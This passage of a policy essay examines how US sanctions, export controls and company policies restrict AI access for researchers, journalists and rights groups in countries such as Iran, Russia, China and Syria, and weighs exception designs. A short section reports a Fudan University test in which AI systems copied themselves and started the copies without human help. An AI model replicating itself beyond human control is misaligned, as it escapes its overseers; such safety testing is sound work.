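Russia was never under a full embargo, and OFAC issued a general licence for internet communications there in April 2022. Companies left anyway, and not always for legal reasons. In February 2022, the domain-name company Namecheap gave its Russian customers a week to leave, citing Russia's conduct in the war. Later withdrawals had more to do with the law. The note-taking service Notion closed Russian accounts in September 2024, when new US limits on certain business software took effect, and cited US restrictions.

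Belarus is not under a full OFAC embargo, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both left it off their lists of supported countries in 2025. Sanctions may not be the reason, so a change in sanctions law would not necessarily lead either company to add it.

### Journals and conferences

Scholarly publishers have faced the same uncertainty for over twenty years. In 2003 OFAC told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that publishes many computing journals, that it needed a licence to edit papers by authors in Iran. OFAC held that the Berman Amendment did not cover editing because editing was a service that improved the material. It reversed that decision in April 2004 and issued a general licence for publishing that December.

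The IEEE ran into trouble again in May 2019, when BIS put Huawei on its list of restricted organisations. The society told its journal editors not to use Huawei employees as peer reviewers, since reviewers see unpublished technical work. Chinese scientists protested, and a Peking University professor resigned from two editorial boards. The IEEE lifted the restriction on 2 June, days after it became public, because the Commerce Department clarified that the rules allowed Huawei's staff to review papers. A quick answer from the regulator was enough to restore access because the IEEE wanted to keep its reviewers and did not need a bank or an app store to agree.

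A similar dispute arose in AI research in March 2026, when NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, published submission rules that excluded organisations on more US government lists than the law required. After Chinese scientific bodies objected and researchers threatened a boycott, NeurIPS narrowed the rule within days and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers. Because Chinese researchers write a large share of the papers at such conferences, they have much more power to resist overcompliance than Iranian or Sudanese researchers do.

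Bezuidenhout and colleagues argued in the journal PLOS ONE in 2019 that the harm sanctions do to academics is easy to overlook and can last a long time. Jafarbeklou describes harm that has little to do with editors, such as Iranian researchers being unable to pay publication charges, society memberships or conference fees because their banks are cut off from international payments.

The law now restricts Iranians more than many publishers do. OFAC suspended five licences in August, including the one for conferences, though Davis Polk notes that licences for some publishing activities remain in place. An American journal can therefore still publish a paper from Tehran, but an American conference will probably need a specific licence before the author can present it, even by video.

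## What excluded users lose, and what they use instead

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran when it released the chatbot in November 2022, but many scientists there were soon using it to write. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, found signs of this in preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before a journal accepts them. Their study is good early evidence that a ban by country does not keep determined users out. It provides little evidence about how much money or effort those users spend to get access, or about people who gave up.

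### ChatGPT where OpenAI did not offer it

Bao and colleagues took abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish copies of them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve", which made its versions easier to recognise. In tests the classifier correctly labelled 97 percent of biology and medicine abstracts and 94 percent of those from arXiv, a preprint site used mainly for computer science, physics and mathematics.

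Researchers ran a classifier that detects ChatGPT use on abstracts from arXiv and the biomedical sites bioRxiv and medRxiv. By August 2023, about 12.6 percent of preprints showed ChatGPT use. The figure was 22 percent for China and 11 percent for countries where OpenAI offered the service. Over the study period, through March 2024, use in barred countries was 7.9 percentage points higher in biology and medicine and 2.2 points higher on arXiv, after adjusting for subject and month. Legal Chinese chatbots cannot explain how the gap began, because the first major one, Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the general public only at the end of August 2023.

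The ban may still have slowed people down at the start. The main analysis found no significant difference in ChatGPT use between barred and permitted countries in the first ten weeks. But when the researchers sorted arXiv preprints by the location of the first or last author, use was statistically significantly lower in barred countries, by 2.5 to 2.9 points. Part of that gap is probably error, since the share of arXiv preprints the classifier flagged was already 1.7 points lower in barred countries before ChatGPT existed.

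High use in China does not prove that the ban had no effect, because Chinese scientists might want help with English so much that they would have used ChatGPT even more without the ban. To test this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, such as China and South Korea, assuming that scientists there want about the same amount of help. Use in the barred countries was no lower than in the others in the first ten weeks and 2.2 points higher over the full period.

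This comparison assumes that Chinese and South Korean scientists have a similar need for English and similar rewards for publishing, because nobody has observed China without the ban. Five countries in the study, including Egypt and Vietnam, gained access during 2023, and Italy lost it for four weeks. Comparing use in these countries before and after the change would be a more direct test, although they produce fewer preprints.

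More than 80 percent of the preprints from barred countries came from China, and nearly all the rest from Russia and Iran, so the results do not apply to Cuba or Syria. The classifier detected only help with writing abstracts. Scientists are also unusually good at finding workarounds and have strong reasons to publish in English. A laboratory that gave up on a project for lack of AI tools would not appear in the data, because it posted no preprint. The study of Iranian GitHub users by Fan and colleagues similarly left out developers who never came back.

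### The price of unofficial access

An abstract that someone polished once on a borrowed account counts the same in these figures as one by a researcher who uses ChatGPT every day, even though the two people do not have equal access.

Unofficial access costs money, even when the service is free elsewhere. Bao and colleagues describe a trade in accounts and intermediary services that began soon after ChatGPT's launch. A buyer has no contract with OpenAI and nobody to complain to when the account stops working. An intermediary may also be able to read whatever passes through it. That matters little for an abstract that will soon be public, but it could endanger a witness whose testimony a rights group is translating.

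Users also take legal risks at home. In February 2024, Iran's Supreme Council of Cyberspace banned unlicensed tools for getting around internet restrictions. Amir Rashidi said in the Center for Human Rights in Iran interview that developers without lawful access to professional tools had to bypass security checks, use false identity documents or stop sharing code. A developer may be able to open an account with a false document, but can hardly use it in an appeal like GitHub's, which requires proof of identity.

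On 20 October 2026, the ChatGPT app began showing users in Iran a message that their country was not supported. A student who had built a thesis around the app lost access to it within hours. According to Gooya News (2026), which relied on the Iranian news agency Fars, the app had worked until then because Iran's communications ministry had arranged a way round the block. If so, the government that filters foreign websites was also deciding whether an American chatbot worked, and a journalist who used it had been depending on the state.

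Behzad Akbari, an Iranian deputy communications minister, says the United States bars Iranians from about 30 percent of the internet's main sites and services, including AI models, cloud services and programming tools. The figure does not separate restrictions required by US law from those companies choose to impose, and Akbari has an obvious reason to leave out the sites that Iran itself blocks.

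### The turn to Chinese models

Many excluded users have the simpler option of a Chinese model whose developer is happy for them to use it. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, offers a free chatbot and publishes its models' weights under a licence that lets anyone adapt them. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89 percent in China, and ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek’s AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) reports Microsoft's figures for Iran and Syria. The growth rates below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

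| Place | DeepSeek's market share, late 2025 | Growth in the share of people using AI, early 2025 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Belarus | 56% | 28% |
| Cuba | 49% | Not given |
| Russia | 43% | 25% |
| Iran | About 25% | 31% |
| Syria | About 23% | Not given |
| World | Not given | 18% |

AI use in Iran, Russia and Belarus has grown faster than the world average, although leading American companies do not officially serve these countries. These growth rates do not show whether use there is high or what it would be with normal access. DeepSeek's large share of AI use in Belarus and Cuba may also represent few users, since overall use is low in both countries.

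Price and the phones people own evidently affect DeepSeek use, as well as sanctions. US law restricts Iran far more than Belarus, yet DeepSeek's share in Iran is less than half its share in Belarus. Phones made by Huawei and other Chinese companies often come with DeepSeek as the default chatbot, and the service needs no credit card. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use in Africa is two to four times as high as in other regions, although most African countries are under no US embargo.

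Microsoft estimates these shares from its own usage data and adjusts them for the devices people use in each country. Iranians and Cubans who hide their location may appear to be in another country, and people have most reason to hide it when they use an American chatbot. DeepSeek's true share in Iran and Cuba could therefore be lower than the table shows.

Russian companies mostly reach Chinese models through Russian clouds. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026), citing the newspaper Kommersant, reports that customers of one provider, MTS Web Services, used 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as in all of 2025. It attributes 261 billion to Alibaba's Qwen, 91 billion to GLM and 81 billion to Kimi. These add up to more than 400 billion, so the figures are best read as approximate. On Yandex's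 platform, Qwen accounted for 21 percent of use and DeepSeek for 13.5 percent.

OpenAI's open-weight models, GPT-OSS, accounted for another 7.5 percent on Yandex. Russians can thus use American models from OpenAI even though the company blocks them from ChatGPT. These figures cover business customers and do not measure how many Russian rights groups or independent researchers use such models.

Unlike an unofficial ChatGPT account, an open-weight model stays available to an excluded user who has downloaded it. A university can also retrain it on medical records without sending the records abroad, and a newspaper can run a small version on one good computer. The strongest open models, such as Kimi K3, need several servers, so most small groups either choose a weaker model or use someone else's machines.

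The supply of Chinese models could also stop. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes leading Chinese developers as sustaining heavy losses with state support. The committees note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Existing copies would still work then, but they would become increasingly outdated. The committees want American alternatives to Chinese models, so they have a reason to stress the danger of dependence. Even so, an Iranian university that relies on Qwen now depends on the Chinese government's decisions instead of the American government's.

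### Censorship and surveillance

Rashidi warned in 2021 that Iranians shut out of American services would turn to local or Chinese ones, and that neither was safe. For AI models, this warning covers two separate risks, because censorship can be trained into the weights, whereas surveillance depends on who runs the model.

There is strong evidence that DeepSeek's models are censored. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. Later that year the security company CrowdStrike tested its own copy of DeepSeek-R1, so filters on DeepSeek's website could not have affected the results. The model's code had security flaws in 19 percent of cases when the request mentioned nothing sensitive, and in 27 percent when it said the code was for an industrial control system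 in Tibet. The model also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

CrowdStrike thought the extra flaws were probably a side effect of political training, not deliberate sabotage. A Tibetan group that used the code would be exposed either way, and it might never notice, because flawed code usually runs normally until someone attacks it.

Retraining can remove some of the censorship. The American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 for this purpose and published the result in February 2025, but few rights groups could do the same themselves. The censorship also matters less to some users than to others, because a model that avoids discussing the Tiananmen Square killings may still translate testimony from an Iranian prison well. Both tests covered 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

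People who use DeepSeek's own chatbot face a serious risk of surveillance, since the company states in its privacy policy that it stores their data in China. In April 2025 South Korea's data protection regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' information, including the text of their prompts, abroad without their consent. A journalist in Minsk who pastes a leaked document into the app is trusting a company that must obey Chinese authorities. If she runs the model on her own computer, DeepSeek receives nothing. If she runs it on a Russian cloud service, her document will be on the servers of a company that answers to the Russian state, which would be a greater concern than the model's Chinese origin.

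The House Homeland Security Committee adds that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, and CrowdStrike's result shows that this can happen. This risk is a stronger reason for caution when a model writes security software or acts on its own than when it summarises a public report.

### University researchers

Some Chinese universities have obtained small numbers of restricted chips. Citing public tender documents, Reuters reported in January 2024 that Tsinghua University had bought about 80 of Nvidia's A100 chips since the 2022 ban. At 16-bit precision, they have about as much computing power as 25 H100s. That would be enough for one research group to adapt models of moderate size, but it is very little for a leading university where many groups compete for computing time.

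A grant that would buy 16 chips in Boston buys between 8 and 10 in Beijing at smugglers' prices. A university that refuses to buy smuggled chips can rent chips abroad within the limits of the November 2026 rule, use Chinese chips with poorer software, or choose questions that take less computing. The last option goes unrecorded because researchers don't publish experiments they decided not to attempt.

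Academics in unrestricted countries are short of chips too. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in 2024, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power at three or less out of five. Only about a tenth had access to H100s. A Chinese group with four old chips may therefore be no worse off than a group in Lisbon. Measuring the loss from export controls would require comparing universities with similar budgets inside and outside the restricted countries, and no published study seems to have done so.

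A university in Khartoum has more urgent problems than US chip rules. Sudan's civil war has closed or damaged much of the country's higher education since 2023, and a licence for eight chips would be useless without a building, electricity and money. The controls would start to matter if the university regained these.

### Rights groups and journalists

The best-documented losses for rights groups concern security. According to the Center for Human Rights in Iran, Iranians used a domestic app store called Cafe Bazaar when Apple would not accept Iranian phone numbers. The store can detect which apps are on a phone, including tools for getting around censorship, and may share this information with the authorities. Rashidi thought poorer people suffered most, because they lacked both the money and the skills to avoid domestic services.

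He also described a harm to people who never wanted an American service. When Iran's banks and government offices relied on foreign internet services, cutting the country off from the world disrupted them too. As they moved to domestic services, a shutdown became less disruptive for the government. Similarly, a country whose offices run on local copies of open-weight models could cut off the internet without losing AI, so it would have one less reason to keep the connection open. Governments order shutdowns for many reasons, so how much difference this makes is a guess.

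AI's value for collecting evidence is clearest in work on Syria. The Syrian Archive, a Berlin-based project, has preserved millions of videos and posts about the war. It worked with VFRAME, a computer vision project, on software that searches such footage for cluster munitions, so investigators do not have to watch it all. This kind of work needs a specialised model and a modest number of chips, but not the newest chatbots. It was done in Germany, where access to hardware and code was unrestricted. A group doing the same work in Damascus in those years would have had neither the chips nor full use of GitHub.

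Venezuelan journalists used AI to protect themselves during the arrests that followed the disputed July 2024 election. Connectas, a journalism organisation based in Colombia, produced news videos with two AI-generated presenters so that no reporter had to appear on screen. Here too, the journalists did much of the work through a partner in another country.

Groups with an office or a trusted partner abroad can keep much of their access, while people who work alone inside the country depend on the tools they can get there. These people are also the least likely to report what they have lost. Telling a surveyor that they cannot analyse their videos of police violence, for example, would reveal that they have such videos.

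### AI safety researchers

Safety researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour need access to the newest ones, because results from an older or weaker model may not apply.

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI systems could copy themselves and start the copy running without human help. They used two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The system built on Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, and the one built on Qwen succeeded in 9. OpenAI and Google had reported that their own, more capable models posed a low risk of this. The Fudan team could not run its full test on those companies' internal systems to settle the disagreement, and neither could an outside researcher in California.

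Much of what safety researchers in China lack is unavailable to outsiders in any country. But they also lack ordinary accounts, which researchers elsewhere can use to send a new model thousands of test questions on the day it is released. Some Chinese groups evidently run such tests anyway. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, launched a public monitoring platform in November 2025 that covers American and European models as well as Chinese ones.

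Open-weight models can replace some of the lost access. A researcher who studies how models deceive their users, for example, can often wait the few months until an open-weight model catches up with the hosted ones. But some research requires the hosted service itself, such as testing whether the classifiers that screen requests to Fable 5 work, because those classifiers exist only on machines that Anthropic controls.

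The order of June 2026 briefly extended this problem to researchers in every country. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 15 June, three days after the order, cybersecurity experts were urging the US government to lift it. These experts were well known and had access to the American press, but a doctoral student in Shanghai who already could not test a model has no comparable way to object.

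Excluding safety researchers also harms people outside their countries. If a team in Shanghai finds a way past a model's safeguards and reports it, users everywhere benefit. A government might still prefer to keep the team out, because the same finding would help an attacker and Chinese rules require companies to report software flaws to the state.

### Why rights groups also ask for controls

Some organisations that defend access to technology have also asked governments to restrict it. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that police in Xinjiang, in western China, used to collect information on residents and flag them for investigation. The app classified 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and VPNs. Human Rights Watch asked foreign governments to use export controls to keep China from obtaining technology used to violate basic rights. That October, BIS put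 28 Chinese organisations on its list of restricted buyers over abuses in Xinjiang, including the camera maker Hikvision and the facial recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii.

Amnesty International reported in 2020 that companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands had sold surveillance technology to buyers in China, including a facial recognition system for the Shanghai police. Amnesty called for stricter European export rules. In July 2021, more than 150 organisations, including Access Now, asked all states to suspend the sale and transfer of surveillance technology until they had rules to protect human rights. Access Now also complained that companies were staying out of Syria after the US eased its sanctions.

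General-purpose AI models have since become tools for repression too. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes customers who used Claude to build systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced such work to people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran. In Mali, a single consultant for the security authorities built a system that collected data from the country's mobile networks. Bezhan's *Anthropic Disrupts Iran's Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents* reports that the Iranian users tried to spy on ethnic minorities and dissidents.

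Older kinds of AI may have done more harm. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, judges that surveillance systems Iran introduced during and after the 2022 protests probably helped it violently suppress unrest in January 2026. This is an intelligence assessment, and it is quite uncertain how many of the arrests or deaths would have happened without those systems.

These cases support some controls, but not the ones that shut out most of civil society. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China or Iran, but people linked to both governments used it anyway. Mali is not under a US embargo, so a ban on embargoed countries would not have covered the consultant. Anthropic found these users because Claude runs on machines it can monitor, and it would not have seen them if they had downloaded an open-weight model. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved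 its most capable models, so restricting only those models would not have stopped any of the spying.

Chip thresholds are also poorly suited to restricting police surveillance. Matching faces takes far less computing than training a large model, and a police force can do it with chips well below the BIS limits. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty asked for narrower rules aimed at police forces, their suppliers and products made for surveillance. Such a rule would have blocked the Shanghai police without affecting a translator in the same city.

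The two demands conflict when the buyer or the product has more than one purpose. An AI server sold to a public university in Xinjiang could support medical research one year and a police contract the next. An exile group that translates Uyghur testimony might reasonably want that sale stopped, even though this would hurt the university's doctors. Civil society has no single interest in such sales, and the people at risk from surveillance are often not the people who would use the chips.

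### Poverty, power cuts and other causes

Much of the global gap in AI use has nothing to do with export controls. Microsoft finds that 27.5 percent of working-age people in the Global North used AI in early 2026, against 15.4 percent in the Global South, and that 70.1 percent in the North have basic digital skills, against 48.2 percent in the South. That is about 39 AI users for every 100 people with those skills in the North, and 32 in the South. If the South had the North's ratio, about 18.9 percent of its working-age people would use AI, still 8.6 points below the North. Differences in skills, and in the electricity and internet access needed to acquire them, are therefore associated with about 70 percent of the 12.1-point gap.

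The calculation is crude because richer countries differ in many other ways. It also includes hundreds of millions of people in countries such as India that have normal access to American chatbots, and it does not describe Iran or Russia, where most people are online. The users in this section face a different combination of obstacles.

| User | Main obstacles | Likely effect of ending US restrictions alone |
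|---|---|---|
| Chinese university that wants to own advanced chips | US licensing, price | Large, if Beijing allowed the imports |
| Lecturer in Shanghai who wants ChatGPT | OpenAI's policy, Chinese filtering | Small |
| Journalist in Tehran who wants a chatbot | Sanctions, cautious companies, Iranian filtering and shutdowns | Moderate, and none during a shutdown |
| University in Khartoum that wants a small cluster | War, money, electricity, US licensing | Small for now |

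Nobody has measured these effects, so the claims about them are judgements. Syria is the best place to measure them. DeepSeek had about 23 percent of the market there in late 2025, just after the main US sanctions ended. If its share falls as American services return, the size of the drop would roughly show how much of its popularity came from users' exclusion from those services, provided that phones, prices and the power supply did not change much at the same time.

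Other losses are harder to measure. Nobody seems to have counted the rights groups that gave up a project because they could not get access to a model, or the people whom authorities identified because they had to use a less secure service. No one has estimated how many hours researchers spend replacing lost accounts. AI companies could supply part of the answer by publishing how many sign-ups they refuse from each country, though that figure would include fraudsters and repeat attempts by the same person, and would miss people who did not try because they expected to be refused.

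## Exceptions that could keep access open

A government that wants to restore some of this access can base an exception on how much a user gets, what the user does with it, who the user is, or where the technology stays. It can also exempt published material or protect companies that serve permitted customers. Each approach allows a different kind of misuse and excludes some legitimate users.

### Small quantities

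The simplest exception lets anyone buy up to a fixed amount. BIS intended its January 2025 small-order exception for quantities it thought posed no significant national security risk. A university had to do little more than sign a form, but a front company could sign the same form, and several such companies could each claim the full amount.

The yearly limit was also high, at more than twice what a data centre may now supply to Chinese and other covered customers without a licence. A limit of 64 H100s per institution, about 1 million TPP, would still cover most academic work. A new version should also allow sales through distributors and transfers within a country, which the old one ruled out. Sellers could record serial numbers at each handover so that BIS could trace the chips later.

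### Named uses

A general licence could cover named uses, such as translating testimony or testing a model's safety. Nobody would have to apply for it, but the supplier would have to decide whether a customer's work fits and pay for the legal advice. Such a licence suits hosted models better than chips, because a provider can see what customers do with their accounts, while a chip seller cannot see what a server does after delivery.

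People can lie about their purpose, and the same request can serve a good purpose or a bad one. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from a programmer fixing it or from someone planning an attack.

The licence should name functions instead of products, to avoid the problem that GitHub has with Copilot. It would still miss people whose work the drafters had not thought of, and people whose suppliers won't serve them even when the licence allows it, as happened under General License D-2. OFAC could write such a licence for Iran, but its stricter policy since September makes a generous new exemption unlikely for now.

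### Approved institutions

The Diffusion Rule included a scheme for vetting data centres. An owner had to apply to BIS, meet security standards, disclose its dealings with governments and armed forces in arms-embargoed countries, and pass a review by several departments. If another company operated the chips, that company needed approval too. BIS planned to publish the names of approved owners, but owners could list a corporate address instead of the data centre's location.

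BIS designed this scheme for cloud companies. An approved company could have installed the equivalent of 40,000 H100s in one country in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027. Few universities could justify the cost of meeting the same security standards for 64 chips.

More recent lists have also favoured governments and large organisations. In July the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) made the United Arab Emirates government and approved commercial entities there eligible for a licence exception for sensitive goods, citing a close military and commercial partnership. It kept licence requirements for advanced chips, with some exceptions. According to Mayer Brown, the "trusted partners" that were first to regain access to Mythos 5 in June 2026 were US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

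A list for civil society would need lighter checks, for example on who controls the institution, whether it works with armed forces and where the equipment will be kept. An approved university could still have a dishonest administrator or take on a military partner later. The list would also miss independent researchers, informal networks and groups that are afraid to appear on it.

### Hosted access and open weights

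A government can let people use a model or a cluster remotely while the weights and chips stay with the provider, which checks customers and can close their accounts. Some people will still get around these checks with stolen accounts or harmless-looking requests. Honest users give up some privacy and depend on a company that may later decide to withdraw access. They also lose access during an internet blackout.

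Hosted access can let researchers do more than chat with a model. The National Deep Inference Fabric, led by Northeastern University, lets researchers inspect and alter the internal calculations of large open-weight models on shared machines. An AI company could offer something similar for its closed models, but it would have to limit what researchers could measure so that nobody could reconstruct the weights from the results.

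The exemption for published research and open weights reaches more people than any other design because it requires no application or screening. Users must still pay for their own hardware, which excludes those who cannot afford it. The exemption also gives every attacker permanent access. Since published weights are already outside BIS's rules, the most useful addition would be to reassure the websites that distribute them. Under the 2000 encryption rules, posting source code publicly did not count as a knowing export to an embargoed country. BIS and OFAC could adopt the same position on published weights and ordinary download services with almost no effort.

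### Protection for suppliers

Governments could also promise not to penalise a company that follows a published set of checks and later discovers that a customer was a front. The checks might include screening customers against sanctions lists, keeping records for a fixed period and closing an account when the government gives notice. The promise would have to cover banks, cloud hosts and app stores as well.

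This protection would put the public at risk, because some front organizations would pass the checks and the government would have nobody to fine. Companies might also do what the list required and stop looking for other warning signs, so the protection should not cover a company that ignored clear evidence. The protection also would not help users whom no company finds profitable to serve.

Since November, BIS has expected data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any indirect ownership by people in arms-embargoed countries. It has also threatened import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion. Both changes give suppliers another reason to refuse small accounts.

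### If one institution in twenty cheats

Suppose BIS lets 500 institutions hold 64 H100s each, and 5 percent of the institutions pass their chips to a prohibited buyer. The loss is 25 × 64 = 1,600 chips, with a combined TPP of about 25 million, roughly twice the November threshold of 12 million. The 5 percent is an assumption, since nobody has run such a scheme.

A cap of 30 chips per institution would reduce the loss to 750, just under the threshold. But with 475 honest institutions and 25 dishonest ones, lowering the cap withholds 19 chips from honest institutions for every chip it withholds from dishonest ones. Many honest users would not notice, because adapting a small model takes only hours on eight chips. Lower caps would, however, restrict laboratories that run large models. Kimi K3 needs 35 H100s at 8 bits per parameter, so a laboratory with 30 chips could run only a compressed copy,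 and one with 16 could not load even a 4-bit copy.

Audits could allow a higher cap. Suppose each institution receives four batches of 16 chips, six months apart, and must pass an inspection before each new batch. If inspectors catch 80 percent of the cheats each time, a cheat who diverts every batch on arrival gets an average of

16 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³) ≈ 20 chips.

The total loss is then about 500. A cheat can defeat this by keeping the chips in place until the last batch arrives and then selling all 64. Later inspections would reveal the theft but probably not recover the chips.

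Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly stop 2 percent of honest institutions at each of the three inspections, they stop about 28 in total, more than the number of cheats, so the scheme needs a quick appeal process. The inspections are affordable. Around 1,400 visits at $5,000 each would cost $7 million, less than 1 percent of the price of the chips at $30,000 each.

With hosted access, the chips stay in the data centre. The 25 cheats can still resell their accounts, giving a prohibited buyer the use of 1,600 chips until the provider notices. If that takes a month, the buyer gets about one forty-eighth of the computing that the same chips would supply over four years if stolen. The buyer would also find it difficult to combine the 25 accounts into one training run if the accounts were with different providers.

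| Design | Chips lost | Share of the November threshold | Cost to honest institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 chips each | 1,600 | 2.1 times | Little |
| 30 chips each | 750 | Just under 1 | Largest open models run only in compressed form |
| 16 chips each | 400 | About half | Largest open models do not fit |
| 64 chips in audited batches | 500 to 1,600 | 0.7 to 2.1 times | An 18-month wait, and 28 institutions wrongly stopped |
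| 64 rented chips each | None, but up to 1,600 misused until the provider notices | Up to 2.1 times, temporarily | Less privacy, and up to $1.1 million a year in rent |

If renting costs two dollars per chip-hour and the chips are in constant use, it becomes more expensive than buying after about 20 months, leaving aside electricity and staff. For a three-month project, renting is much cheaper.

### Will people exploit any exception?

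Opponents of exceptions can argue that the share of cheats would rise above 5 percent if cheating were very profitable. At the assumed price, 64 H100s cost $1.9 million, and reselling them at smugglers' prices, one and a half to two times as high, would bring a profit of about $1 million to $1.9 million. BIS has also argued that armed forces and intelligence services in countries of concern could use even small numbers of advanced chips.

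The usual reply is that small-scale use adds little to a large state's capability. In the earlier delay model, the 1,600 diverted chips would shorten China's lag by about two and a half hours. BIS's argument is stronger for a military project that needs few chips, but an army that needs 64 chips can already get them from smugglers.

This reply fails for a model that can do serious harm in a single user's hands. If each of N approved users has an independent chance p of misusing the model, the chance that at least one does so is

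1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a thousand, the chance is about 4 percent for 40 users, 39 percent for 500 and over 99 percent for 5,000. Limiting each user's computing helps very little if one break-in takes only a few hours. It would also help very little with a biology model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, because a few conversations might be enough.

Safeguards and monitoring can stop some of these attempts, and the extra risk shrinks once an open-weight model offers the same ability. Until then, an exception for such a model has to depend on the user and the model's capabilities. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control describing the technical features that concern it. Developers would then know which models need strict access controls and could leave the rest open.

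### Trusted-access programmes

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic took different approaches to how many people could use their models that are good at finding security flaws. Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview because it considered the model too dangerous for wide release, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026).

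In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI says it wants "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, and does not think it should centrally decide who may defend themselves. Approved users get versions of existing models that refuse fewer security requests. Those who pass further checks can request GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI trained for defensive work and released first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits for defensive projects, which reduces their costs but does not change who is eligible for access.

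In *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, a Japanese-language application form for business customers, OpenAI says it does not expect the checks to prevent all misuse. The checks can also reject legitimate applicants. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an anonymous security researcher says OpenAI turned down an application that had passed the identity check, and support staff could not refer the case to anyone else. Anthropic's equivalent programme had accepted the same person at once. Alenezi's *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* reports similar trouble in Saudi Arabia, which is on OpenAI's list of supported countries. These are individual complaints, so they don't show how often the checks fail.

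According to Business Today (2026), Anthropic widened its scheme in June, extending early access to Mythos to more than 150 organisations in over 15 countries, including India, if they met its security requirements. Its separate Cyber Verification Program requires most members to agree to data retention and limits them to work on their own organisation's systems unless they apply separately to do more. A charity that checks the security of other charities' websites would therefore need to apply separately.

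Neither company's programme exempts researchers from its country restrictions. A security researcher in Tehran or Shanghai has to satisfy those restrictions before offering any evidence about their work.

### Shared public compute

Governments also fund computing power that researchers can use for free or at low cost, but they mostly reserve it for researchers in their own countries. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource serves researchers and educators based in the United States. EuroHPC, Europe's supercomputing partnership, accepts applications from organisations in the European Union and associated countries. The UK's AI Research Resource, which includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer, serves researchers based in Britain. Brazilian institutions can apply for time on Santos Dumont, a supercomputer at a national laboratory.

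People in excluded countries usually need a partner at an eligible institution, and sanctions may still prevent that partner from helping them. A public scheme for foreign researchers would be easier to monitor than hundreds of small clusters, because one operator could check every project. But it would need a government willing to spend money on people who do not vote in its elections.

### Identity checks that endanger users

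A passport check reassures a provider that a customer is a real person and not on a sanctions list. It also creates a record linking an activist's legal name to an account, and perhaps to everything they have typed. The activist's own government might get that record by hacking the company or its identity-checking contractor, bribing an employee, or making a legal demand in a country where the company has staff. The government might not need the record if police can seize a phone that holds the confirmation email.

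When Anthropic checks identity, it asks for an original government photo ID and may also require a live selfie. It accepts documents from most countries but not student cards, employee badges or temporary paper IDs. This excludes some refugees and means a university cannot vouch for its students by issuing them cards.

An intermediary abroad could reduce the danger. A rights organisation in Berlin might hold one account, check its members itself and let them use the model under false names, so the provider would know only the organisation. But the organisation would then hold a list of activists that a hostile government would want to steal. An infiltrator could also misuse the shared account and get everyone cut off. OpenAI's and Anthropic's security programmes also make it harder to work through an intermediary. OpenAI may limit access through outside platforms, where it knows less about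 users and their purposes, and Anthropic requires separate approval for external work.

To reduce the risk of keeping identity records, a provider or its contractor could check a document, store only the fact that the person passed, and delete the image. Blind signatures, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in 1982, go further by letting a sponsor vouch for someone without learning which account they open.

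The sponsor has a public key (n, e) and a secret key d. The activist picks a random number m as a token and another, r, to disguise it. She sends the sponsor m × r^e, calculated modulo n (keeping only the remainder after division by n). The sponsor checks who she is and signs the disguised number with the secret key, which gives m^d × r. She divides by r to get m^d, a valid signature on a token the sponsor has never seen. The provider can confirm the signature with the public key without learning her name.

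The activist could still be identified from her internet address or the names in her documents. If her sponsor has vouched for only 20 people, an investigator who knows which sponsor signed the token has just 20 suspects. The activist could also sell the token, and if the holder misuses the model, neither the sponsor nor the provider can identify the person responsible. Tokens that expire after a few weeks would limit resale, but she would have to contact the sponsor more often.

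Sponsorship by an institution is simpler and has a partial precedent, since GitHub's Iran licence lets a university open an account for its students. It works well when the institution is independent, but a public university in Tehran or Beijing may have to tell the state which students asked for access. A student expelled for protesting would have no sponsor. A foreign university or professional society would be safer, but it would mostly help people who already have contacts abroad.

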